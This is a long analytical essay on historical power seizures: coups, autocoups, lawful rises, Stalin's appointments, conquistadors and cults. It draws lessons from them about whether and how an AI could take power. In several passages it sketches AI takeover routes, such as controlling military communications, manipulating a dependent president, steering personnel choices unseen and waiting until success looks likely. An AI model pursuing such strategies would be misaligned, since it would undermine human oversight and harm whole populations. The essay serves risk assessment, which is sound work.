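Some of these figures are uncertain. The table in Zhu's thesis lists no successes in three refusals to accept election results, while the text lists one success in four. The text also describes President Sukarno's attempt to become Indonesia's president for life as a failure, although the table lists seven successes in seven such attempts. With so few cases, reclassifying one can greatly change a method's success rate.

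The definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "self-coup". Zhu left out 229 of the 279 cases in an earlier dataset because the leaders gained power without extending their time in office. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, but Zhu counts the case only from 1993, when a new constitution allowed him to run again.

In another respect the definition is very broad, since it includes changes made legally. Zhu's examples include Carlos Menem of Argentina, who won a second term after a 1994 constitutional amendment allowed one re-election, and Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who stepped down after his second term. If a legislature changes a term limit by the proper procedure, the rules then grant the leader the extra time, so it is hard to call the result a power grab.

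Leaving out the whole re-election category raises the success rate from 77% to 83% (38 of 46), so these lawful cases do not seem to inflate it. The bigger difficulty is that success and failure mean different things for coups and autocoups. A coup has to remove a leader, whereas an autocoup only has to keep one in place. Many leaders whose autocoups fail serve out their terms, while failed coup plotters may be executed.

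Leaders succeeded about three-quarters of the time, even though failure does them so little harm that one would expect them to try when their chances are poor. This suggests that holding office is a large advantage. Zhu attributes this advantage to leaders' influence over courts, legislatures and security services, and to their gradual, seemingly legal methods. Leaders who removed term limits, declared themselves rulers for life, delayed or cancelled elections, or installed a figurehead succeeded in all 28 cases in the table. According to Zhu, this is because only leaders whom nobody could stop tried anything so blatant.

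Institutions that a leader has not captured can still stop him. In 1999, Argentina's Supreme Court unanimously rejected Menem's argument for a third term. Refusing to accept an election result is one of the least successful methods, and it requires a leader to defy a public count of votes. Zhu's example is Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 US presidential election.

Democracy protects less well against autocoups than against coups. By Zhu's count, 30 of 83 autocoups (36%) took place in democracies, compared with 99 of 493 coups (20%). All but one of those 30 autocoups were in presidential systems.

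### Why success rates are not odds

Zhu counted 491 coups in more than 12,000 country-years, so plotters struck in only about 4% of them. Like Capozza, he explains this by arguing that plotters act only when the likely rewards justify the risk. Nobody can measure the value of ruling a country or the harm of being executed, so Zhu treats the two as roughly equal. Under that assumption, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is more than 50%.

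Suppose 1,000 officers would like to rule. A hundred of them have well-placed friends and a 50% chance of success, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. If only the first group acts, historians will record 100 coup attempts and 50 successes. If all 1,000 had tried, 95 would have succeeded, or 9.5%. A randomly chosen officer who relied on the historical record would therefore overestimate his chances about fivefold.

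Trends in coup attempts are consistent with this explanation. Baker and colleagues found that attempts have become somewhat less frequent in recent decades but that their success rate has stayed fairly stable. If governments became harder to overthrow, plotters with poor prospects would not try, and those who did try might succeed about as often as before. A steady success rate is therefore not evidence that governments have stayed equally vulnerable.

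Baker and colleagues also found that richer, faster-growing, longer-lasting and more democratic regimes faced fewer coup attempts. These traits predicted much less well whether an attempt would succeed, perhaps partly because the researchers had thousands of country-years for studying when attempts occur but only a few hundred coups for studying which succeed. Measures to prevent coups were, if anything, more common in weaker regimes. The researchers suggest that threatened rulers adopt these measures, so comparing countries with and without them could make useful precautions look harmful.

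Plotters do not calculate as neatly as the theory suggests. If every plotter needed at least a 50% chance of success and judged it correctly, the average success rate would be well above 50%, because some would have much better odds. Zhu answers that some plotters are irrational and others act to save themselves, as Idi Amin did in Uganda in 1971 when the president was trying to remove him from his command. Combat officers are harder to explain. To accept a 29% chance, an officer would have to want victory about two and a half times as much as he feared failure. Some must have misjudged their chances. In Zhu's tabulation, all 13 coup attempts in Venezuela failed.

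So the recorded success rates reflect both the plotters' real chances and their mistakes. They do not show how an average officer would have done, let alone someone outside the army.

### What a failed coup does to the next attempt

A failed coup also shifts power from a ruler's allies to the ruler. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied how much personal control dictators in 114 countries had over appointments, the security forces and the ruling party between 1946 and 2010. They compared dictatorships after a failed coup with weighted combinations of similar countries that had not had one, and found that failed coups led to sharp increases in personal control.

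In Svolik's account, dictators accumulate power through small, hard-to-detect steps. Under the proposed mechanism, a failed coup also lets a dictator take large steps openly, because it reveals who is disloyal and leaves his remaining allies less able to threaten him. Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya with a council of twelve officers until some of them joined a failed coup in 1975. He then cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977.

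Powell and Thyne argue that failed coups can also push rulers towards democratic reforms. Full transitions to democracy are rare, however, and Timoneda and colleagues think that a failed coup much more often strengthens the personal control of the ruler it was meant to remove.

Leaving out tenures shorter than 180 days, Zhu found no significant difference in how long leaders stayed in power after gaining or keeping it through coups, autocoups or regular means. The type of regime mattered more. Leaders backed by a dominant party were less likely to lose power than those in military or personalist regimes.

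### An agent without rank or office

These datasets all exclude attempts by agents with no position in the state. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other state elites, Albrecht and colleagues count only those led by officers, and Zhu counts autocoups, which require a sitting leader. The lack of successful outsiders therefore does not show that an outsider cannot win, and the 50% figure is not an estimate of an AI's chances.

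The success rates of different groups are more informative than the overall rate. Sitting leaders and elite officers succeeded roughly three-quarters of the time, and combat officers less than a third. Combat officers had weapons, comrades and a place in the chain of command, so an AI with none of these would presumably be less likely than they were to succeed in an ordinary coup.

That conclusion depends on what an insider's position provides. An AI would need robots or human accomplices to detain a president, but if it handled an army's messages, it might control what officers hear, as a general does, without holding any rank. An AI could also help a president extend his rule, since he already holds the office that seems to make self-coups so successful. He would still be the ruler, so the AI would gain lasting control only if he came to depend on it or it could manipulate him.

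The selection problem also affects how reassuring it is that an AI has never tried to seize power. Most countries have no coup in most years, but in some of those years officers are waiting for better odds. Years without an attempt by an AI could likewise mean that AI systems do not want power, or that they do not yet expect to win.

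## Case histories of rulers and conquerors

Counts of coups compare different people in different countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of a plotter's position from that of his talent, but a few men tried twice. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, Adolf Hitler and Hugo Chávez each failed to take power by force, entered office lawfully some years later, and then gained much more power than the office gave them. They were older and better known the second time, but most of the other differences were in their circumstances.

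### Three men who failed by force and returned through office

Louis-Napoleon, a nephew of Napoleon I, had spent most of his life in exile when he tried to start a mutiny in the Strasbourg garrison in October 1836. Several officers and some of the artillery joined him, but loyal troops disarmed them within hours and the government shipped him to America. In August 1840 he hired a steamer in England and tried again at Boulogne. *Procès de Napoléon-Louis Bonaparte et de ses coaccusés*, a record of his trial published in Paris that year, describes an armed landing with a few devoted supporters. The garrison did not join them. Louis-Napoleon received a life sentence and escaped from prison six years later.

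Both of Louis-Napoleon's plans relied on soldiers rallying to the name Bonaparte. In 1848, a revolution overthrew the monarchy, and the new republic gave the vote to nearly all adult men. The name had failed to win over a garrison, but it now won him about three-quarters of the vote for president. Voters risked nothing by supporting him, while soldiers who joined him at Boulogne would have risked a firing squad.

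The constitution barred Louis-Napoleon from a second consecutive term as president, and in July 1851 the Assembly fell short of the three-quarters majority it needed to change that. He had already dismissed the general who commanded the troops in Paris and sympathised with the Assembly. His half-brother, Auguste de Morny, had been urging a coup, and Ortzen's *Operation Rubicon, December 1851* describes a walk in the palace gardens that summer during which Louis-Napoleon finally agreed. Before acting, he put trusted men in charge of the war ministry and the Paris police. Morny took over the interior ministry on the morning of the coup, 2 December.

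Police arrested Louis-Napoléon's leading opponents in their beds, and soldiers crushed the resistance that followed, probably killing several hundred people in Paris. With the opposition silenced, voters then approved the coup in a plebiscite by about 7.4 million to 640,000. Anceau notes in *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851* that people usually treat it as an unforgivable crime, in contrast to Napoleon's supposedly bloodless coup of 1799. It nonetheless succeeded, and Louis-Napoléon became emperor a year later. Only a handful of confidants had planned it, but unlike the conspirators of 1840, they held the offices that sent orders to the army and the police.

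In November 1923, Hitler, then the leader of a small Bavarian party, burst into a Munich beer hall with armed men and forced Bavaria's leaders at gunpoint to promise to support a march on Berlin. Once they were free, they repudiated the promise and called out troops and police. The next day, police fired on about 2,000 marchers and ended the putsch. A sympathetic court sentenced Hitler to five years in prison, but he was released within nine months.

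By 1932 the Nazis were the largest party in the German parliament, with 37% of the vote in July and 33% in November, and they had hundreds of thousands of storm troopers. Neither the votes nor the storm troopers were enough to put Hitler in government. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933 because conservative politicians around the president believed they could control him in a cabinet with only three Nazis. One of the three, Hermann Göring, took charge of the police in Prussia, by far the largest German state, and enrolled tens of thousands of storm troopers and their allies as auxiliaries. After a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree allowed the police to jail Communist deputies. In March, the deputies who remained voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without them.

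The army, which had helped to put down the putsch, stood aside. Hitler secured its support in 1934 by murdering the leaders of the storm troopers, whom the generals saw as rivals. After Hindenburg died that August, soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally.

Chávez was a lieutenant colonel in the Venezuelan paratroopers. In February 1992 he and other mid-ranking officers gained control of several cities but failed to capture the president. The government let him go on live television to tell his comrades to surrender. He took responsibility for the defeat and said they had failed "for now". The short broadcast made him famous. A new president released him from prison in 1994. In December 1998, after a fall in oil prices and the collapse of the two parties that had governed for decades, he won the presidency with 56% of the vote.

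The following year, voters approved an assembly to write a new constitution, and his allies won more than 90% of the seats. The new constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. It is debatable whether this was a power grab. The old constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court allowed the referendum and voters approved the new constitution. He still did not fully control the army. In April 2002, senior officers removed him from office, but loyal soldiers and large crowds brought him back two days later.

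By their second attempt to take power, Louis-Napoleon, Hitler and Chávez had each gained a mass following and a lawful office. Conservatives who expected to manage Louis-Napoleon and Hitler helped both of them into office, whereas Chávez defeated most of the established elite at the polls. None of the three controlled the state's forces before taking office, but office gave them the right to choose commanders, and all three used it. Louis-Napoleon did so before his coup, and Chávez did so most thoroughly after he nearly lost power in a coup against him.

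Popularity alone was evidently not enough to bring these men to office. Each had also built a following that made him hard to exclude, so his rise was not simply luck. But each benefited from an upheaval he had not caused: a revolution, the Depression, an oil slump. Because so many factors changed together, these histories cannot show how much each contributed.

All three careers also depended on governments treating failed plotters leniently rather than executing them. If an AI's attempt failed, its developer would probably retrain or withdraw it, unless the developer considered it too useful to give up or did not recognise the attempt as a bid for power.

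### Two presidents against their parliaments

Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea were already presidents. Each faced a parliament controlled by his opponents and sent soldiers against it.

On 5 April 1992, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, where his party held fewer than a quarter of the seats in each chamber. Tanks and troops surrounded the building, and the military high command publicly backed him. His intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had spent the previous two years helping to place friendly officers in senior posts. Peru had recently suffered hyperinflation and was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. In polls, more than 70% of Peruvians approved of the move. Members of Congress met elsewhere and swore in the vice-president as the lawful president, but no soldiers followed him. Foreign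 pressure pushed Fujimori to hold elections for a new congress that November, but he governed until 2000.

Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that lawmakers got through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police at the National Assembly and voted to repeal it. The cabinet then had to lift martial law. The episode lasted about six hours. Military commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, but they did not do so.

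Yoon had not won over even his own ministers. He summoned 11 of them shortly before the broadcast, and several testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. According to Kim, the Seoul High Court found that he had called nine others too late or not at all, and that he had falsified the official proclamation to hide this. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence, which also covered his use of presidential guards to resist arrest. A life sentence for rebellion was still under appeal at the time.

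Both presidents were legally in command of the army, so legal command cannot explain why only Fujimori won. One explanation is the loyalty of the officers. Another is public opinion, since crowds gathered outside the Assembly in Seoul to oppose the soldiers. A third is South Korea's constitution, which lets a majority of the Assembly end martial law. The Assembly's vote was broadcast live and, in Singh's terms, showed every hesitant officer and minister at the same time that Yoon was going to lose. Peru's Congress had no equivalent, because troops kept it out of its chamber. Two cases are too few to choose among the three explanations.

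Whether machines would have helped Yoon depends on what their designers had told them to obey. Machines that obeyed the president might have prevented the vote, while machines that obeyed the constitution would have withdrawn as soon as it passed, perhaps more promptly than the soldiers did.

### Stalin's control of appointments

Joseph Stalin took power without a coup. In April 1922, he became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, an administrative post that his better-known colleagues did not want. Leon Trotsky, who led the Red Army, seemed much more dangerous than Stalin.

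The general secretary's staff assigned party officials to thousands of posts, including as provincial secretaries. Those secretaries strongly influenced who became delegates to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the top leadership and confirmed the general secretary. As general secretary, Stalin could therefore help choose the people who would later vote on whether to keep him.

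Vladimir Lenin, already gravely ill, warned at the end of 1922 that Stalin had concentrated enormous power, and soon added that the party should remove him. After Lenin died, the party's leaders considered the warning but kept Stalin. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev defended him because they wanted his help against Trotsky, who lost control of the army in January 1925. When Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin later that year, the party congress voted them down by 559 to 65. Stalin then defeated his next ally, Nikolai Bukharin, and by the end of 1929 he had no serious rival.

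This resembles the series of small, hard-to-detect power grabs in Svolik's model, except that Lenin did detect them and said so. His colleagues failed to act because each feared another rival more than Stalin.

Some historians doubt that the secretariat could keep track of so many appointees. They think provincial secretaries supported Stalin largely because he protected them from local rivals. In that case, he gave them job security in return for loyalty, much as a ruler in selectorate theory rewards his winning coalition for its support. On either account, the appointees knew that they owed their jobs to Stalin and that he could remove them.

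An AI that screens candidates or drafts personnel decisions could influence who holds an organisation's important posts without holding one itself. The people it favoured would not know of its role, so they would not be grateful to it. It would therefore have to select people already inclined to do what it wanted. This control would be weaker than Stalin's but harder for rivals to notice.

### The conquistador argument

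All of these rulers belonged to the state they took over. An AI might be more of an outsider, so Kokotajlo looked for precedents among the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century. He was arguing against a simple model of takeover, described in his *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, in which an AI must become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Since an AI would start in a laboratory with few resources, the model implies that it could win only with godlike technology.

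His first counterexample is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Cortés took the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, hostage in his own palace. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. An uprising drove him out of the capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1520, but he returned with native allies and took the city in 1521.

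Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush, and gave orders through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with little information about the place and its members are fighting each other. He attributes the conquests to technology, strategy and diplomacy that were better than the defenders', but not overwhelmingly so. He argues that weapons were not enough, because he doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and sailed home. He guesses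 that the Europeans' other advantage was experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for a century, while the Europeans' opponents had never dealt with such people.

When a listener suggested that steel armour made the Spaniards almost invulnerable, Kokotajlo answered that many had exchanged it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Some military historians think he underrates the technological gap, especially horses, steel weapons and ships. If they are right, the cases are weaker evidence of what an agent with a modest advantage could do.

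Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, a would-be conqueror has to seem a better choice to support than his rivals and beat them one at a time, gaining new allies for the next battle with each victory. He concludes that a conflict involving AI might be between two groups of humans, one of them with AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots.

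### Native allies, disease and civil war

Native allies made up nearly the whole army at the final siege of Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were between 0.5% and 1.2% of the force. Brokmann (2021), in *Impacto militar de la caída de Tenochtitlan*, gives about 1,500 Spaniards and 200,000 to 300,000 allies. That is 133 to 200 allies for each Spaniard, although he puts the ratio at 200 to 300. All of these numbers are rough, but they all show that a thousand Spaniards did not defeat an empire alone.

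Cortés depended on allies from early on. In 1519, Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to his 500 men, according to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), thinks the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. Tlaxcala also supplied food, knowledge of the terrain and a place to retreat. Texcoco, once one of the Aztecs' two main partners, became a base for the war against them, according to Cervera Obregón (2021).

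None of this contradicts the diplomatic model, and Kokotajlo himself said that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. The more damaging objection comes from the historian Navarrete (2021), who in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* finds it impossible to believe that Cortés really commanded the rulers of Tlaxcala, Texcoco or Chalco. They were richer and stronger than he was, and he needed their food to survive. Everything he knew about local politics came from them through his interpreter, Malintzin, so he can hardly have understood it better than they did.

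Navarrete's best evidence is that Cortés and his allies disagreed about strategy. After fleeing the capital, Cortés wanted to attack it directly, but his allies proposed, or imposed, a long campaign against the cities that paid the Aztecs tribute. The campaign let the allies install friendly rulers in those cities and gain power themselves. It also destroyed the tribute network that Cortés had hoped to take over intact. Navarrete thinks the familiar story of a Spanish commander and his native helpers comes from Cortés's letters to the king, which were legal arguments in his own defence.

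If so, Cortés is a poor example of superior cunning. He may have been useful to a coalition that was pursuing its own war. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Yet Tlaxcala had not managed to defeat the Aztecs before the Spaniards came. Even Brokmann calls the Spaniards' limited military help significant, so a small newcomer can change the outcome of a war without commanding the side it joins.

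The Spaniards also ended up ruling their allies, which is the most relevant part of the story for AI. Brokmann writes that the native armies saw themselves as the real victors in 1521, and that Cortés probably lacked the authority to stop them from sacking the city. The allies expected new rulers to collect the old tribute, as before. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires taxed their subjects but mostly left local politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Spanish control tightened over decades, though Tlaxcala kept partial autonomy for the rest of the century.

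Kokotajlo overstates Cortés's speed in saying that he ruled Mexico two years after arriving. The slower conquest is hardly more reassuring, because Cortés's allies misjudged what kind of partner he was and realized it too late to reverse the result. People who accepted an AI's help against a rival might make the same mistake. But Cortés could count on more ships and settlers from Spain. An AI without comparable support would have to outgrow its allies using resources they might be able to withhold.

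The other main objection concerns disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, and Noticonquista (2021) lists both smallpox and the allies' military campaigns among the causes of the Aztecs' decline before the siege. Brokmann writes that epidemics halved the population. In Peru, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the emperor and his heir shortly before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons fought a civil war over the throne. On this view, the Spaniards conquered states that were already collapsing, and an AI could not expect such an opportunity unless it created one.

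Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories, partly because neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. The timing in Mexico also supports him. Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed Cortés's allies too. Even half of a population of several million would still be thousands of times larger than Cortés's expedition.

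That last argument is based only on how many people an epidemic kills. Losing a ruler, his heir and many commanders within a few weeks can damage a state more than losing half of its soldiers, because it leaves people unsure whom to obey. Peru is a better example of this than Mexico.

The argument therefore depends heavily on Afonso, whose case is weaker than it looks. He captured ports, not the empires behind them. *Myths of military revolution*, an article by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, on the London Review Bookshop's site, Europeans won supremacy at sea "by default" because the land-based powers mostly did not care about it. Portuguese ships were formidable,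 so "by default" may go too far. Still, taking something the strongest states hardly value is different from conquering them. An AI might well begin that way, but it would still depend on those states' tolerance.

### The missing failures

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquests from one small region in one generation are unlikely to be luck, and he found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would exist. That prediction was a real test, but an easy one, because a search for successful conquerors will not find those who failed.

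Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that about six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas. Some attacks on organised opponents also failed. Afonso was wounded in a disastrous attack on Calicut in 1510 and failed to take Aden in 1513. The Spaniards needed some twenty years and several campaigns to subdue most of Yucatán, where the Maya lived in many small states and had no emperor to take hostage. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. A centralised state gives an intruder a single target, so an AI might find one government easier to take over than a world with two hundred of them.

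The record of men who gained power through office after a failed coup also omits most of the failures. General Erich Ludendorff marched beside Hitler in the failed Munich putsch of 1923 and was then much more famous than him. The court acquitted Ludendorff, and he ran for president in 1925 but received about 1% of the vote. Wolfgang Kapp, who briefly seized Berlin in 1920, died in custody two years later. Historians remember Ludendorff because he was a war hero and Kapp because he held a capital for several days. Most people who wanted to rule a country never got that far and have no biographies.

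Case histories cannot show what share of ambitious people succeed. A few genuine examples are enough to support Kokotajlo's claim that small forces can occasionally take large states. Estimating how often they succeed would require a list of every small expedition against a larger state, including those that failed before anyone recorded their aims.

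## Studies of cult leaders

The sociologist Eileen Barker counted the people a cult failed to recruit, whereas nobody listed the conquistadors who failed. In the 1970s she began to study the Unification Church, a new religion whose members, popularly known as Moonies, believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. Many parents and journalists thought it brainwashed the young. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how she tracked over a thousand people who signed up for the church's live-in workshops in and around London in 1979, including those who left and never came back.

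In everyday use, a cult is a small movement intensely devoted to a leader or his teaching. Sociologists usually prefer "new religious movement", because "cult" implies that a group is dangerous before anyone has studied it.

### A yield of four percent

About 90% of the people Barker tracked had no further involvement with the church. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, gives 10% instead of 8%, but the same 4% figure. Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 potential recruits in the United States at about the same time and got very similar results.

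The church failed despite trying hard to recruit its guests. According to Sexton, the hosts never left a guest alone, smothered him with affection and withheld important facts. Among the American members, 18% admitted that they had not realised whose church it was until after they joined. Barker concluded that people could resist these techniques, and that many who initially gave in later recovered.

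Defenders of the mind-control theory reply that 4% is a remarkably high recruitment rate. Only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings came forward when he called them, and they then went back to their jobs and families, whereas the Moonies who stayed gave up both to work for the church. The comparison somewhat overstates the Moonies' success, since people who agree to a residential workshop with strangers are already more interested than most people in a stadium. Still, 4% is high, because few organisations could turn that share of their weekend guests into full-time workers.

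Recruiting through workshops is still a poor way to take over a country. At that rate, the church would have needed about 14 million workshop guests to win 1% of Britain's population. Barker at one point put its British membership at under 150, and Sexton put it at about 500 in 1984.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Psychologists and psychiatrists have tended to see cult membership as something a group does to a helpless victim, while sociologists have mostly rejected that view. In *Religious Movements*, a 1986 review of the research, Barker objects that supporters of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members. They relied on former members, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which kidnappers, often hired by the family, held a convert until he renounced the faith. Former members who had left by themselves gave noticeably milder accounts.

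Current members' testimony has a weakness too, because a person under strong influence might also insist that he had chosen freely. Barker partly avoided this problem by comparing people who joined with people who did not, and the joiners did not appear especially suggestible.

The defenders also argue that low recruitment does not disprove mind control, just as a net exists even if most fish swim through it. That is true, but because they define mind control by the conditions a group creates rather than by its results, no recruitment figure could count against the theory.

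Barker's *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014) reports that American courts eventually ruled the brainwashing hypothesis unscientific and refused to admit it as evidence. The argument has since returned in terms of coercion. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), from an Australian state inquiry, recommends a criminal offence of group-based coercion, under which a victim's apparent consent would be no defence if the group had obtained it by coercion. Bitter Winter, a magazine that defends religious minorities, accused the inquiry of wanting to institutionalise "anti-cult ideology".

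Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different stages of membership. Barker's percentages measure how many people a group can draw in and keep, but they are little help in judging what it can do to the few who stay. The psychologists have the stronger case on that question.

### How control works on those who stay

Recruitment often begins with someone the recruit already trusts. The Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high‑control groups* reports on 317 replies to an anonymous questionnaire, in which 38.2% named a friend or relative as the first contact and a further 22.1% had grown up in the group. One respondent described recruiters who posed as fellow newcomers, befriended the target and reported to their superiors. Respondents volunteered, and most described serious harm, so the figures show how the worst groups work but can't be used to estimate how common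 such groups are.

Of the respondents, 77.9% reported being cut off from family and friends. Barker noticed a subtler kind of isolation when she lived in Unification centres. Members could not discuss their doubts with outsiders, whom they regarded as satanic, or with one another, because a fellow member might feel obliged to tell the leaders. A centre could therefore be full of doubters who each believed everyone else was devout. Some confided in Barker. The officers Singh studied were in much the same position before a coup, when each had to guess what the others would do.

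The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo shows how commitments can grow from there. Its founder, Asahara Shōkō, started a yoga group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he later asked devotees to leave their families, live in communes, fast and accept beatings as spiritual discipline. In 1988 a member died during these exercises, and the leaders hid the death. Taguchi Shūji, who had helped hide it, decided to leave and tell the public. Other members killed him on Asahara's orders in 1989. Each step gave participants another reason to stay, since leaving now meant admitting to a crime.

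Asahara could ask followers to kill because he alone decided what an act meant. He taught that Taguchi would have spent aeons in hell for harming the movement, and that killing him would therefore save him. Later that year Asahara chose a follower who was a qualified doctor to help kill a lawyer investigating Aum. The doctor said afterwards that he had felt elated at being chosen.

The same monopoly on interpretation protects a leader from his mistakes. Weber thought that a charismatic leader must prove himself, but followers may let the leader judge the evidence. Barker lists several explanations a prophet can give when the world doesn't end on the predicted date: it did end, but in the spirit world; the group's efforts prevented the disaster; or the prediction was a test of faith.

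Lieutenants then carry the leader's orders to followers he seldom meets. In Aum, senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour, sometimes by suggesting people to attack. Aum also kept parts of its hierarchy hidden from one another, and even some high-ranking members seem not to have known how far the weapons programme had gone. In the Peoples Temple, Jim Jones's movement, the lieutenants were often young, college-educated white recruits, particularly women, according to CDAMM's *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*. Most of the congregation was poorer, and many members were black.

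The deaths at Jonestown are usually cited as evidence of how far a cult leader's control can go. The community had rehearsed the suicide several times, and many adults evidently obeyed to the end. But nearly 300 of the more than 900 dead were under 17 and had no choice. Barker also notes that several people had been shot as they tried to escape into the jungle. Some of those who died could therefore see that they might be shot if they ran.

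### Three attempts to turn followers into public power

Barker estimated in 1986 that individual movements seldom had more than a few thousand members, and many never reached a hundred. Even the Unification Church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more may have passed through it in the 1970s. A few thousand people who will do anything are too few to win a national election, but they can greatly help a politician in a close local race.

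After Jim Jones moved his church, the Peoples Temple, to San Francisco in the mid-1970s, its members canvassed for the mayoral candidate George Moscone and filled the seats at his rallies. In *Jim Jones support Moscone campaign*, the reporter Marshall Kilduff called Jones "a ready-made army" for politicians. The Temple gave politicians only token sums of money, according to the American broadcaster PBS, but it could guarantee a crowd.

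Moscone won the December 1975 runoff by about 4,000 votes, and some Temple members took the credit. In *Archived Site*, from Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, Jones's son Jim Jones Jr. recalled 13 buses bringing voters into the city with perhaps 70 people on each, or about 900 people if each bus made one trip. *Peoples Temple*, from Gather the People, gives a total of more than 2,000 voters and 150 campaign workers. If each of those voters cast one ballot, and none would otherwise have voted, Moscone would still have won without them. But Jones Jr. also remembered people going "from precinct to precinct to vote", which suggests that some voted more than once. If so, nobody can say how much the Temple affected the result.

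Jones's reward came slowly and gave him only limited power in one city agency. A Temple spokesman sat on the committee that reviewed names for city posts, yet no Temple member was among the first 100 nominations. In March 1976 Jones turned down Moscone's offer of a seat on the Human Rights Commission, which was much the same job he had held in Indianapolis 15 years earlier. He joined the city's Housing Authority that October. The historian John Baranski notes in *San Francisco Housing Authority and Mayor Moscone* that the mayor lobbied to make him its chair. According to Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, Jones was able to hire three Temple leaders there. He left for Guyana in August 1977, less than a year after joining the Authority, as a magazine published former members' accounts of beatings and fraud. He never returned.

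The followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh tried to gain power without a patron. In 1981 his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, bought a 64,000-acre ranch in Oregon, which became the commune of Rajneeshpuram. In April 1982, according to the Oregon History Project, she sent about 60 followers to live in the nearby village of Antelope to win its council elections that November. The village had only a few dozen other residents, and the followers won.

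In 1984 Sheela tried the same thing on Wasco County, where two seats on the governing body were up for election. The commune bused in homeless people from across the United States, perhaps 3,500 at the peak, promising free food and lodging. This raised Rajneeshpuram's population to around 7,000 in a county with about 12,000 registered voters, according to Offbeat Oregon. Sheela and other leaders also had food in local restaurants poisoned with salmonella. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* explains that they hoped to make opponents too ill to vote. More than 700 people fell ill.

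The New Republic's *Bhagwan’s Biggest Gamble* describes how the plan failed. Followers delivered more than 3,000 registration cards, but on 10 October the county clerk stopped registering voters because she suspected fraud, and the state required new applicants to attend hearings. At the first hearing, officials accepted 14 of about 200 people. Many of the homeless guests had already left in disgust. Only 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, after the commune reportedly spent more than $1 million. The rest of the county took more interest than usual, and Archives West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records, 1981-1990* reports a record turnout of 92%.

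Aum's attempt was the most hopeless of the three. Asahara and 24 followers stood for the Japanese parliament in February 1990, and all of them lost badly. He blamed a conspiracy, and soon taught that only his followers could survive the coming apocalypse. In 1994 Aum set up its own government with 22 "ministries" and Asahara as sacred ruler, though it governed nobody outside the movement. In March 1995, with a police raid approaching, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The police raided Aum's buildings two days later and later arrested its entire leadership. Between 80% and 90% of the members left.

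Aum's severity attracted about 1,100 people who renounced the world, but it put off most young Japanese, and its membership in Japan probably never passed 10,000. Abroad, it had some success only in Russia. Sheela and Asahara also understood outsiders poorly. People who spend their days among believers hear few honest objections, and what impresses believers can look ridiculous or alarming to everyone else. In Oregon, nothing the commune did to its own members affected officials, who could change the registration procedure within days.

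### Hong Xiuquan's kingdom

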